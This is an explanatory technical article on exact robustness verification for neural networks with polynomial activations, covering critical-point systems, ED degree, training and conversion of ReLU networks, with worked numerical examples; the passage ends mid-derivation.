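# Exact robustness verification of neural networks with polynomial activations

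## The question, and what polynomial activations change

A neural network classifier takes a list of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns k scores, one for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Someone with access to the network can search for a small change to the input that alters the prediction. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and it is often too small for a person to see. Robustness verification means trying to prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes a trained network's prediction on a given input.

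A neural network applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each hidden unit between its linear layers. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, and most verifiers rely on its simple shape. *Algebraic Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies networks that use a polynomial instead, usually t² or t³. Every score is then a polynomial in the input, so verification becomes the algebraic problem of finding the distance from a point to the zero set of a polynomial.

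Call the input under examination the test point, ξ, and let c be the class that the network assigns to it. The Euclidean ball of radius ε around ξ contains every input x whose straight-line distance to ξ, the square root of Σ(xᵢ − ξᵢ)², is below ε. The network is robust at ξ for that radius if it assigns class c to everything in the ball. (Much of the verification literature instead limits how far any single coordinate may move, which turns the ball into a cube. A certificate for one shape is not a certificate for the other.)

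The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Scores vary continuously, so a straight line from ξ to an input of another class must pass through a tie. The distance from ξ to the nearest boundary point is the robustness margin, γ. Knowing γ answers the question for every radius ε, because the prediction holds throughout the ball when ε is at most γ, and any larger ball contains a tie. For one rival class c′, the ties are the zeros of the score difference B(x) = f_c(x) − f_c′(x). With three or more classes, some zeros of B are only ties below first place, but these don't affect the computation of γ.

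### Sound, complete and exact

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it certifies every input that is. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) relates both properties to v*, the smallest value of the score difference over the allowed perturbations. If v* is positive, the rival class scores lower under every allowed perturbation. A method that finds v* exactly is sound and complete. Many methods compute only a lower bound on v*, which takes less computation. They are sound, because a positive lower bound implies that v* is positive, but incomplete. For example, if v* is 0.3 and the lower bound is −0.1, the input is robust but the method cannot certify it.

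Exact verification, as Alexandr and colleagues use the idea, means computing γ itself instead of a bound on it.

Adversarial attacks give upper bounds on v*. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at an allowed input, moves repeatedly in the direction that lowers the score difference, and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. If it reaches a negative value, it has found a counterexample, which settles the question. If it stops at a positive value, we know the score difference only at the points it visited. The score difference generally has several local minima, and the attack may have stopped at one that isn't the lowest.

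Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks that are not robust on selected inputs but whose counterexamples are designed to escape attacks. For each of these inputs, they picked a perturbation in advance and trained the network to misclassify the perturbed input by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack found the planted counterexample, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

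The benchmark also exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, so a proof that an algorithm is sound does not guarantee that its implementation is. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier case from the field's 2023 annual competition, where the Marabou team reported 100% verification on a benchmark of vision transformers. The result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No other participant had managed to refute any instance in that benchmark, so comparing the tools' results would not have revealed the error.

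The competition's current rules reflect the same difficulty. The organisers generally do not know the right answer to an instance, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must provide a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. Very close to the decision boundary, rounding can make two programs that run the same network disagree about which class wins, so even this check is not always conclusive. The 2026 rules allow an output error of up to 0.0001 in a counterexample, but a counterexample that needs this tolerance cannot refute another tool's proof.

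### Many flat pieces, or one curved surface

A ReLU unit has two states, one in which its input is negative and it outputs zero, and one in which it passes its input through unchanged. When the state of every unit is fixed, the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The input space therefore splits into regions, one for each pattern of states that occurs. Ten hidden units allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Within each region, the score difference has the form a·x + b, so any decision boundary there is part of a hyperplane.

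The nearest point to ξ on a hyperplane is the foot of the perpendicular from ξ, and a short formula gives it. If the foot falls outside the region, the nearest point of that piece lies on its edge. Alexandr and colleagues point out in an appendix that each piece has the lowest possible algebraic complexity, and that a ReLU network is hard to verify because of the number of relevant pieces and the way they fit together. That number can become very large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on all of them.

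With polynomial activations, a single polynomial describes each score over the entire input space, so the space is no longer divided into regions. The boundary with a given rival class is the surface B(x) = 0. This surface is curved and can have many points where the line to ξ meets it at a right angle. These are the critical points, and each one with real coordinates is a candidate for the nearest point to ξ. The problem is still difficult, but the difficulty now comes from the number of candidates on one surface instead of the number of regions.

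The degree of that surface depends on depth. A hidden unit in a network with one layer of squaring computes (w·x + b)², a polynomial of degree 2, and the scores are weighted sums of such terms, so they have degree 2 as well. A second hidden layer squares weighted sums of quadratics, and the result has degree 4. With a single input x, for instance, the first layer might compute (x + 1)² and the second

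(2(x + 1)² − 3)² = 4(x + 1)⁴ − 12(x + 1)² + 9.

Each hidden layer with activation degree d multiplies the degree by d, so s hidden layers give a total degree of D = dˢ, unless the weights cancel the leading terms. Three layers of squaring give degree 8, two cubic layers give 9, and three cubic layers give 27. Alexandr and colleagues caution that a polynomial formed by composition has a special structure and can have far fewer critical points than an arbitrary polynomial of the same degree.

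The name "polynomial network" also belongs to a different architecture, the one that Abad Rocamora and colleagues verify. Those networks have no activation function. They start from a linear function of the input z, x⁽¹⁾ = W₁ᵀz, and then repeat the step

x⁽ⁿ⁾ = (Wₙᵀz) ⊙ x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ + x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each step multiplies the current features by a fresh linear function of the input, which raises the degree by one. Depth therefore adds to the degree in this architecture, while in a network with polynomial activations it multiplies: degree 8 takes seven such products, or three layers of squaring. In both cases the scores are polynomials, so the distance problem has the same form. The formulas that Alexandr and colleagues derive for the number of critical points depend on where the activations sit, and they do not transfer. Nor do the two groups use the same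 kind of algorithm. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cut the set of allowed perturbations into ever smaller boxes and bound the score difference on each, a technique called branch and bound.

### Why it helps to find every candidate

We can work out the candidates by hand for a small network with two inputs, two hidden units that compute x₁² and x₂², and scores f₁ = 4 and f₂ = x₁² + 4x₂². The decision boundary is the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4, which is four units wide and two high, and the network predicts class 1 inside it. For the test point ξ = (1, 0.2), there are four critical points.

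| Critical point | Distance from ξ | Role |
|---|---|---|
| (1.23, 0.79) | 0.63 | nearest point of the boundary |
| (1.48, −0.67) | 1.00 | nearer than its neighbours, but not the nearest |
| (1.96, −0.21) | 1.04 | farther than its neighbours |
| (−2.00, −0.04) | 3.01 | farthest point of the boundary |

Suppose a local search starts at the bottom of the ellipse and follows the boundary as long as the distance to ξ decreases. It stops at (1.48, −0.67), where a small step in either direction increases the distance, and returns a margin of 1.00. Certifying a radius of 0.8 on that basis would be wrong, because the upper side of the ellipse passes within 0.63 of ξ. Restarting from the top would fix this case, but with many inputs we can't tell how many restarts are enough.

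The alternative is to write down the conditions that every critical point satisfies and find all the solutions. The unknowns are the n coordinates of x and a multiplier λ. One equation requires x to lie on the boundary, and n more require the line from x to ξ to be perpendicular to the boundary. Each equation generically removes one degree of freedom, so these n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns leave finitely many isolated points. A property is generic if it holds for all choices of the numbers involved except a set of measure zero defined by polynomial equations. One exception is a circular boundary with ξ at its centre, where every boundary point is critical. Moving ξ off the centre by any amount leaves only two critical points.

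How many solutions an equation has depends on which numbers are allowed. The equation t² = a has two real solutions when a is positive and none when a is negative. Over the complex numbers, where −1 has a square root, it has two solutions in both cases, and they merge only at a = 0. Critical points behave the same way. When the test point of the ellipse moves from (1, 0.2) to (1, 0.5), two of the four real critical points take on non-real coordinates, but the total over the complex numbers is still four. Alexandr and colleagues work through a network of the same size whose boundary is a hyperbola. A generic test point again has four complex critical points, of which two or four are real depending on where the test point lies.

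Solving over the complex numbers is useful even though only real inputs matter, because the total number of complex solutions is the same for all generic test points and can be used to check whether any are missing. The number of real solutions changes from one test point to the next, so someone who looks only for those can't tell whether they have found them all. Alexandr and colleagues use the complex total, called the Euclidean distance (ED) degree, to measure how hard a network is to verify. A flat piece of a ReLU boundary has ED degree 1, and the ellipse has ED degree 4.

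Bézout's eighteenth-century bound gives a cruder number before any solving starts. A system of m polynomial equations in m unknowns has at most d₁·d₂·…·d_m isolated complex solutions, where dᵢ is the degree of the i-th equation. For the ellipse, the system has three equations of degree 2, so the bound is 8, twice the true count. In general, a boundary of degree D in n inputs leads to n + 1 equations of degree D and a bound of Dⁿ⁺¹. With eight inputs and one cubic layer, the bound is 3⁹ = 19,683. A second cubic layer raises it to 9⁹, about 387 million. The true counts are much lower, and a good part of the practical work is avoiding unnecessary computation caused by the excess in the bound.

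Once the list is complete, the rest is simple. The nearest boundary point has real coordinates and satisfies the critical equations, so it must be on the list. Discard the solutions that are not real, compute the distance from ξ to each of the others, and the smallest distance is γ. The outcome does not depend on a starting guess, because the list includes the candidates in every valley. (Homotopy continuation, which deforms an already solved system into the one at hand, is the tool for producing the list.)

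The argument needs the boundary to be smooth at its nearest point. Where a surface crosses itself, all the partial derivatives of B are zero, no perpendicular direction exists, and the point may not satisfy the equations with the multiplier. This does not happen for generic weights, because the output biases shift B by a constant, and for any given polynomial only finitely many values of the constant produce a surface with such a point.

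## Choosing and training the network

The first decision is whether to train a network with polynomial activations or to convert an existing ReLU network by replacing each ReLU with a polynomial approximation. The algebraic method analyses a network trained with polynomial activations directly, so its certificates need no adjustment. Conversion avoids most of the computation needed for training, but a certificate for the converted network does not apply to the original. Training is therefore preferable where possible, if the resulting network is accurate enough for its task.

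### What a fixed degree rules out

Leshno and co-authors proved in 1993 that networks with one hidden layer and a continuous activation function are universal approximators if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Universal approximation means that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance, some wide enough network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the set.

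If the activation is a polynomial of degree d, each unit in a single hidden layer computes a polynomial of degree at most d in the inputs, and so does any weighted sum of the units. Such a network therefore cannot approximate every continuous function, however wide it is. A polynomial of degree at most d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients, which is 165 for eight inputs and a cubic activation. A single cubic layer with 165 hidden units can produce all of these polynomials, so further width adds no new functions. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (Chong, 2020) gives an algebraic proof of the universal approximation theorem and shows that the same number of units with a non-polynomial activation can approximate all of these polynomials as closely as desired. Adding more units with a non-polynomial activation continues to extend what the network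 can approximate.

Polynomial activations limit how accurately a network can approximate some functions, such as |x| on the interval [−1, 1]. The best quadratic approximation, x² + 1/8, has a maximum error of 1/8, so a single layer of squaring units cannot do better at any width. Raising the total degree D reduces the error slowly. Bernstein showed in 1914 that the smallest possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/D, and at D = 8 it is still about 0.035.

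The tutorial *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) extends the negative result to multilayer networks, but this is correct only if depth is limited. In *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations*, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025) point out that Kidger and Lyons later showed polynomial activations to be universal in networks of limited width and unlimited depth. Exact verification requires fixing both the degree and the depth, because the number of critical points grows with them. The limit D = dˢ then applies.

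A classifier can do well despite this limit because it only has to give the right class the highest score on the inputs it receives, not match a target function everywhere. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much a low degree reduces accuracy.

### Degree, depth and width

Most experiments use a learned polynomial such as at² + bt + c as the activation, while Alexandr and colleagues derive their formulas for the pure power tᵈ. For degree 2 the difference is harmless. Completing the square gives

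at² + bt + c = a(t + b/2a)² + (c − b²/4a),

so a feedforward network can absorb the shift b/2a into the bias before the activation, and the factor a and the remaining constant into the next layer. Any network with learned quadratic activations is thus also a network with activation t², with the same width and depth. The same trick removes the quadratic term from a cubic but generally leaves a linear term behind. A learned cubic network still has polynomial scores, and its margin is still computable, but the counting formulas for t³ need not apply to it.

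Biases matter for accuracy as well. Without them, a network with one layer of squaring gives x and −x identical scores.

Adding layers raises the degree with few extra parameters, but the network can represent only a small subset of the polynomials of that degree. With eight inputs, a general polynomial of degree 8 has 12,870 coefficients, while a network with three squaring layers of 20 units each and two output scores has 1,062 weights and biases. A sensible approach is to start with one hidden layer that uses t² or t³ as its activation, measure its accuracy, and add width before adding depth or raising the degree.

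### Keeping the values in range

ReLU grows in proportion to its input, whereas a polynomial grows faster, and stacking layers compounds the effect. For example, three squaring units in a row turn x into x⁸. At x = 2, the output is 256 and the slope is 1,024. At x = 0.5, the output is about 0.004 and the slope is about 0.06. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, so it overshoots in the first case and hardly moves in the second. The same growth occurs after training when an input lies outside the range of the training data.

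Al Hossain and Rahman (2025), in *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks*, combine two remedies for unstable training. They start from a polynomial fitted to ReLU on an interval [−B, B]. During training they add a penalty of exp(|u| − αB) − 1 whenever the input u to an activation exceeds αB in size, where α is between 0 and 1. They also cap the size of the gradients, except those for the parameters of batch normalisation (a step that rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance). When they capped those gradients too, training at degree 8 collapsed completely. Many runs diverged with only one remedy or neither, and runs occasionally failed even with both.

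If B is too small, the values leave the interval and training becomes unstable, but if it is too large, the polynomial fits ReLU poorly near zero, where most values lie. Al Hossain and Rahman recommend a B near the lower end of the stable range. They used 10 to 14 for degree 2, 20 to 30 for degree 4 and 35 for degree 8.

Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim control the growth through the starting values instead. They write the activation in terms of Hermite polynomials, a family that is convenient when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution:

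F(x) = a₀ + a₁x + (a₂/2)(x² − 1) + (a₃/6)(x³ − 3x).

For such inputs, the mean square of F is a₀² + a₁² + a₂²/2 + a₃²/6, and the mean square of its slope is a₁² + a₂² + a₃²/2. Setting a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1 and a₀² = 5/6 makes both equal to 2.5. At the start of training, a single scaling of the weights then keeps both the values and the gradients at a steady size from layer to layer. This may fail later because the slope of F has no upper limit.

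For exact verification, the finished network must still be a polynomial, which rules out some common components. Batch normalisation is harmless, because after training it uses fixed constants and merges into the neighbouring linear layer. Average pooling is linear, and dropout, which switches off random units, is used only during training. A final softmax is also harmless, because it preserves the order of the scores. Max pooling takes a maximum, and layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so neither is polynomial. Nor is a clamp, which cuts values off at ±T. In *AutoPoly-HE*, Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues (2026) place a clamp before each learned polynomial and describe the result as using only linear operations, but the clamp splits each activation into three pieces. Removing the clamp after training leaves a polynomial that can behave quite differently outside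 [−T, T].

Remedies that rely on training data are also incomplete, because a perturbed input may push a unit out of its intended range even if no training example does. The scores can then change quickly enough to create a decision boundary close to the test point. The exact margin accounts for any such boundary.

### Accuracy against ReLU

Al Hossain and Rahman compared polynomial activations with ReLU on seven datasets. They used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, for images and audio, and a plain seven-layer network for recognising human activity from motion sensors.

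| Dataset | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 89% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 63% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| UCI-HAR (activity) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Capture-24 (activity) | 74% | 75% | 76% | 76% |
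| Speech Commands (audio) | 96% | 96% | 96% | 97% |

Replacing ReLU with squaring lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points on any of these datasets, and higher-degree polynomials recover most of the loss. The ReLU baseline is modest, however. Al Hossain and Rahman trained most networks for only 30 epochs (passes through the data), and ResNet-18 with ReLU usually reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10 after longer training. It is unclear whether the polynomial versions would improve as much.

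Elkhatib and colleagues report lower figures for the same architecture, 85.93% on CIFAR-10 with degree 2 and 57.48% on CIFAR-100 with degree 3, even though their networks start from pretrained weights. On both datasets, the gap between the two training methods is larger than the gap between degrees 2 and 8 in Al Hossain and Rahman's results. The training method therefore seems to matter more than the exact degree of the polynomial.

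These results show that polynomial activations are not inherently inaccurate, but they come from networks far too complex for exact algebraic verification. ResNet-18 applies 17 activations in succession, so squaring at each one gives a total degree of up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072, in 3,072 input variables for a CIFAR image. The results do not establish that a network with one or two hidden layers, a handful of inputs and a total degree of 2 to 9 will be good enough for a given task, so this has to be tested case by case.

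### Where polynomial networks are already in use

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The schemes commonly used for neural networks support only addition and multiplication, so a network that runs entirely under encryption needs polynomial activations. Successive multiplications take a lot of computation, so low-degree activations are preferable, as they are for exact verification.

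One approach is to use polynomials that closely approximate ReLU. *Activate Me!* (2025) traces the progress of this approach on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, another convolutional network. A 2022 system reached 91.31% accuracy and took 2,271 seconds, and a later one reached 92.04% in 255 seconds per image. *Pacifo* (2026) compares such approximations by degree. Polynomials of degree 28 and 50 need 10 and 12 levels of multiplication, while its own quadratic needs 2. Replacing ReLU with this quadratic, with the help of knowledge distillation, changed the accuracy of two ResNet-20 variants on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.27 percentage points. In knowledge distillation, one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. The gap between high-degree polynomials and quadratics is even wider for verification, since three hidden layers of degree 28 have a total degree of 21,952, compared with 8 for three quadratic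 layers.

Small networks that run on encrypted data are the most natural candidates for exact verification. Al Hossain and Rahman ran a five-layer network with quadratic activations on encrypted UCI-HAR data and obtained 94.7% accuracy, the same as without encryption, at 177 seconds per sample. The vision transformers of Elkhatib and colleagues reach up to 94.77% on CIFAR-10, but they process the image unencrypted and encrypt only a summary vector for the last step, so most of the network is not polynomial.

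Bilinear layers lead to polynomials by another route. They compute two linear functions of the input and multiply them entry by entry, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), so each output is quadratic. Since

uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4,

a bilinear unit is equivalent to two squaring units, and the theory for t² applies to it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study these layers because their weights are easier to interpret. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories. After equal numbers of epochs, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 (lower is better), against 1.321 for a model with SwiGLU, the gated activation common in current language models. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

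Larger networks have also worked well with polynomial activations. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, with the cubic activation described above. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 18.82 on held-out text, compared with 19.32 for the standard GELU activation. In the image classifier ConvNeXt-T, the cubic reached 82.22% accuracy on ImageNet and GELU reached 82.06%. All four figures are averages over five runs.

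Neither of these models is a polynomial as a whole, because both contain layer normalisation, and GPT-2 also contains softmax attention. The two activations that Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Polynomial Composition Activations* are not polynomials themselves. The first is a sum of powers of ReLU, and the second divides each vector of powers by its length. Models with about 1.3 billion parameters averaged 58.22% on six benchmarks with the first and 58.68% with the second, against 57.47% with SwiGLU. These results are not evidence for pure polynomials, which Zhuo and colleagues say tend to underperform. A transformer can come closer to a polynomial if its attention is bilinear too. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such models performed about as well as standard ones.

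### Converting a ReLU network

Suppose the ReLU network already exists. Because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the approximation of |x| by x² + 1/8 gives

p(x) = x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16.

The error p(x) − ReLU(x) equals ½[(|x| − ½)² − ⅛]. On [−1, 1] it reaches +1/16 at x = −1, 0 and 1, and −1/16 at x = −½ and ½. By a theorem of Chebyshev, these five alternating extremes show that no polynomial of degree 3 or less has a smaller maximum error on this interval. Outside the interval, the error grows quickly. For example, p(−10) is about 45, while ReLU(−10) is 0.

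The error of a polynomial approximation to ReLU grows in proportion to the width of the interval. On [−B, B] the best quadratic is x²/(2B) + x/2 + B/16, with error B/16. For B = 7 this error is 0.44, and the degree-4 approximation in *PRISM* (2025) still has an error of 0.331 on the same interval.

These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Let R be the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit of a layer, and suppose the previous layer's outputs are off by at most e. Then the new outputs are off by at most Re + 1/16, because ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. With R = 4, the bound is 1/16 after one layer, 5/16 after two and 21/16 after three.

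The bound holds only if every input to p stays in [−1, 1] for every point of the ball around the test point. *PRISM* bases its interval on the observation that about 99.7% of the activations on CIFAR-10 lay in [−3, 3], which is reasonable for accuracy but does not guarantee that perturbed inputs stay in range. In the first layer, the range is easy to compute. Over a ball of radius ε around ξ, w·x + b varies between w·ξ + b − ε‖w‖ and w·ξ + b + ε‖w‖. For later layers, one can carry lower and upper bounds forward through each operation, a technique called interval bound propagation, which the verifier of Abad Rocamora and colleagues also uses.

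A robustness certificate for the converted network can carry over to the original if each class score differs by at most η between the two networks throughout the ball. The gap between the scores of class c and a rival class then differs by at most 2η, since one score may fall by η while the other rises by η. The original network is therefore robust if the converted network's smallest score gap in the ball, which Alexandr and colleagues call the worst-case margin δ(ε), exceeds 2η. Showing that the distance γ to the converted network's boundary exceeds ε is not enough, because it guarantees only that the gap is positive.

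The difference can be drastic. Suppose a ReLU network with one input x has scores f₁ = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| and f₂ = 0.1. Conversion turns f₁ into x² + 1/8, so the gap f₁ − f₂ becomes x² + 0.025, which is positive for every real x. The converted network therefore has no decision boundary, and its robustness margin is infinite. But the original network predicts class 2 whenever |x| is below 0.1, so its true margin at the test point ξ = 0.5 is 0.4.

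The 2η condition avoids this mistake. Here η = 1/8, so the gap x² + 0.025 must exceed 0.25 throughout the ball, which holds for radii up to about 0.026. The certificate is correct but covers only a fifteenth of the true margin. In this example only f₁ has an error, so a gap of 1/8 is enough, and the certified radius rises to about 0.18.

The distance method can check the stronger condition by subtracting 2η from the score of class c, which only changes an output bias, and computing the distance from ξ to the new boundary. If the shifted gap is positive at ξ and the new distance is at least ε, the original gap stays positive throughout the ball. The same allowance accounts for the rounding errors of encrypted inference, which uses approximate arithmetic.

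Anyone who can replace the original network can avoid the transfer by deploying the converted one, usually after some further training. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually making its gating function linear, although the later *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) states that bilinear layers require training from scratch. After 400 million tokens of further training, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained the same way with its original gating function.

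## Writing the robustness question as a system of equations

Fix one rival class c′. The nearest input at which c′ ties with c for first place solves this problem:

minimise ½ Σ(xᵢ − ξᵢ)²

subject to f_c(x) = f_c′(x), and fᵢ(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every other class i.

Half the squared distance is a polynomial and has its minimum at the same point as the distance. The equation requires two classes to have equal scores at x, and the inequalities ensure that no third class scores higher there. The robustness margin γ is the smallest distance found by solving the problem for each of the k − 1 rivals.

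Leave the third classes aside for a moment and write B = f_c − f_c′ as before. The gradient ∇B(x), which is the vector of partial derivatives of B, is perpendicular to the boundary at x. If the line from ξ to x leaned to one side, sliding x along the boundary would shorten it. At the nearest point, x − ξ must therefore be a multiple of the gradient:

x − ξ = λ∇B(x).

The multiplier λ is an extra unknown whose absolute value is the distance from ξ to x divided by the length of the gradient. B is positive at ξ and falls to zero at the nearest boundary point, so the path to that point runs against the gradient and λ is negative. A critical point with positive λ therefore can't be the nearest one. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) prove that λ is negative at the nearest point for smooth two-class boundaries in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*.

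### The full conditions

Each third class i adds an inequality with its own multiplier νᵢ. The resulting equations are part of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for problems with inequalities.

| Equation | How many | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x − ξ − λ∇B(x) + Σνᵢ(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f_c(x)) = 0 | n | no small move that respects the constraints shortens the distance |
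| B(x) = 0 | 1 | c and c′ tie |
| νᵢ(fᵢ(x) − f_c(x)) = 0 | k − 2 | class i either ties as well or plays no part |

That makes n + k − 1 equations in the n coordinates of x, the multiplier λ and the k − 2 multipliers νᵢ. The conditions also require νᵢ ≥ 0 and fᵢ(x) ≤ f_c(x). An equation solver can't use these inequalities directly, so solutions that violate them are discarded afterwards.

Alexandr and colleagues consider that the full system takes too much computation to solve in practice. For a network with eight inputs, ten classes and one squaring layer, the system for each of the nine rivals has nine equations of degree 2 and eight of degree 3. Bézout's bound on the number of solutions is 2⁹ · 3⁸, or about 3.4 million, per rival. Leaving out the third classes lowers the bound to 2⁹ = 512.

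### Dropping the third classes

Removing the inequalities and their multipliers leaves the critical system:

x − ξ = λ∇B(x), B(x) = 0.

The reduced problem has n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns, however many classes there are, but its solutions can include points where the two classes tie while another class scores higher. For example, suppose a network with one input has scores f₁ = 4, f₂ = 4x² and f₃ = x², and let ξ = 0. Class 1 has the highest score at ξ. It ties with class 2 at x = ±1 and with class 3 at x = ±2, but at x = ±2 class 2 scores 16. The reduced problem for class 3 returns a distance of 2, even though the prediction never changes from class 1 to class 3.

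This does not change the margin here, because class 2 gives a distance of 1 and the margin is the smaller of the two distances. In general, let γ̃ be the smallest distance from ξ to any tie between c and a rival, whether or not the tie is for first place. Alexandr and colleagues prove that γ̃ = γ if c is the only class with the highest score at ξ.

One direction is immediate. Every tie for first place is a tie, so γ̃ can't exceed γ.

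For the other direction, let x* be the nearest tie of any kind, at distance γ̃, and suppose that some third class ℓ scores higher than c there. Along the line segment from ξ to x*, the difference f_c − f_ℓ changes continuously from positive to negative, so it is zero at some point strictly in between. Classes c and ℓ tie at that point, which is closer to ξ than x* is, contradicting the choice of x* as the nearest tie. Hence no class scores higher than c at x*, so the tie there is for first place and γ is at most γ̃.

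The proof uses only continuity, so it also covers ReLU networks. However, it applies only to the minimum distance over all rivals, not to the distance for each one. As the three-class example shows, the reduced distance for one rival can be shorter than the distance at which that rival actually wins, or finite when the rival never wins. Finding the distance from an input to one particular wrong class therefore still requires checking the remaining classes.

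Brau and colleagues had already split the problem into one for each rival class, using the constraint f_c ≤ f_c′ instead of an exact tie. They also tried combining the k − 1 problems into one by subtracting the highest rival score from f_c. This reduces the work of a numerical search, but the maximum of several polynomials is generally not a polynomial, so the algebraic method needs one system per rival.

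### A worked example

Alexandr and colleagues give a network with two inputs, two squaring units and two classes. The hidden units compute u² and v², where

u = x₁ + 2x₂ and v = 3x₁ + x₂ + 1,

and the scores are f₁ = 2u² + v² + 2 and f₂ = u² + 2v² + 1. At the test point ξ = (1, 0), u is 1 and v is 4. The scores are 20 and 34, so the network predicts class 2 and

B = f₂ − f₁ = v² − u² − 1 = 8x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂.

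Alexandr and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and get (x₁ + 2x₂)² − (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + 1, which has the same zeros. The boundary is a hyperbola. The network predicts class 1 between the two branches and class 2 to the left of the left branch and to the right of the right branch, where the test point lies.

The critical system is

x₁ − 1 = λ(16x₁ + 2x₂ + 6)

x₂ = λ(2x₁ − 6x₂ + 2)

8x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 3x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂ = 0.

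For any fixed λ, the first two equations are linear in x₁ and x₂. Solving them, and writing μ = 10λ to keep the numbers small, gives

x₁ = (5 + 6μ + 2μ²) / 5(1 − μ − μ²)

x₂ = (2μ − μ²) / 5(1 − μ − μ²).

Substituting these into the third equation and multiplying by (1 − μ − μ²)² leaves a polynomial in μ alone:

μ⁴ + 2μ³ − 6μ² − 22μ − 14 = 0.

| μ | Critical point | Distance from ξ |
|---|---|---|
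| −0.885 | (0.228, −0.464) | 0.901 |
| 2.990 | (−0.747, 0.054) | 1.748 |
| −2.053 + 1.037i | (−0.14 + 0.07i, 0.40 + 0.44i) | not a real input |
| −2.053 − 1.037i | (−0.14 − 0.07i, 0.40 − 0.44i) | not a real input |

The margin is therefore about 0.901. We can check the nearest point without the quartic. At that point, u ≈ −0.699 and v ≈ 1.220, so v² − u² ≈ 1.489 − 0.489 = 1 and the point is on the boundary. The gradient of B there is about (8.72, 5.24), and −0.0885 times this vector is (−0.772, −0.464), which is the step from ξ to the point.

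The second real point is the nearest point of the left branch. Like the search on the ellipse in the first section, a search that moves along this branch would stop at this point and return a margin of 1.748, nearly twice the true value. A certificate for a radius of 1.5 would then be false, because the input (0.2, −0.5) is only 0.943 from ξ and its scores are 4.49 for class 1 and 4.06 for class 2. The positive value of λ at this point reveals the error.

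A search that starts from ξ does better but can still miss the nearest boundary point. DeepFool, a fast attack that Brau and colleagues describe, replaces B with its linear approximation at the current input, moves to the nearest zero of that approximation, and repeats. On this network it settles after four steps near (0.086, −0.206), at a distance of 0.937. That point is on the right branch, but the line from ξ doesn't meet the boundary at a right angle there, so it isn't even a critical point. Each step follows the gradient at a different point, and the procedure never corrects the overall direction.

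Brau and colleagues use a simpler search, which follows the gradient at ξ in a straight line until the prediction changes. Here it gives 0.947. Their contribution is a bound on the search's error. If ξ is close enough to the boundary, the true distance is at least the search result divided by a chosen factor ρ between √2 and 2. With ρ = 1.5, for example, the result would certify a radius of 0.631. The threshold for "close enough" depends on the first and second derivatives of B. They say that finding the best threshold in theory would take complete knowledge of B's stationary points, and in practice they estimate it by experiment.

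### One equation for a single squaring layer

The elimination in the example works for every network with one squaring layer, whatever the number of inputs. With h hidden units, the score difference is

B(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ(wⱼ·x + βⱼ)² + β₀,

where wⱼ and βⱼ are the weights and bias of hidden unit j, αⱼ is the difference between its two output weights, and β₀ is the difference between the output biases. Expanding the squares gives

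B(x) = xᵀAx + b·x + q,

with a symmetric matrix A = Σⱼ αⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, a vector b and a constant q. The gradient is 2Ax + b, so the first part of the critical system becomes

(I − 2λA)x = ξ + λb.

This is linear in x once λ is fixed. A symmetric matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors, and rotating the coordinate axes onto them changes no distances. In the rotated coordinates the equations separate:

(1 − 2σᵢλ)xᵢ = ξᵢ + λbᵢ,

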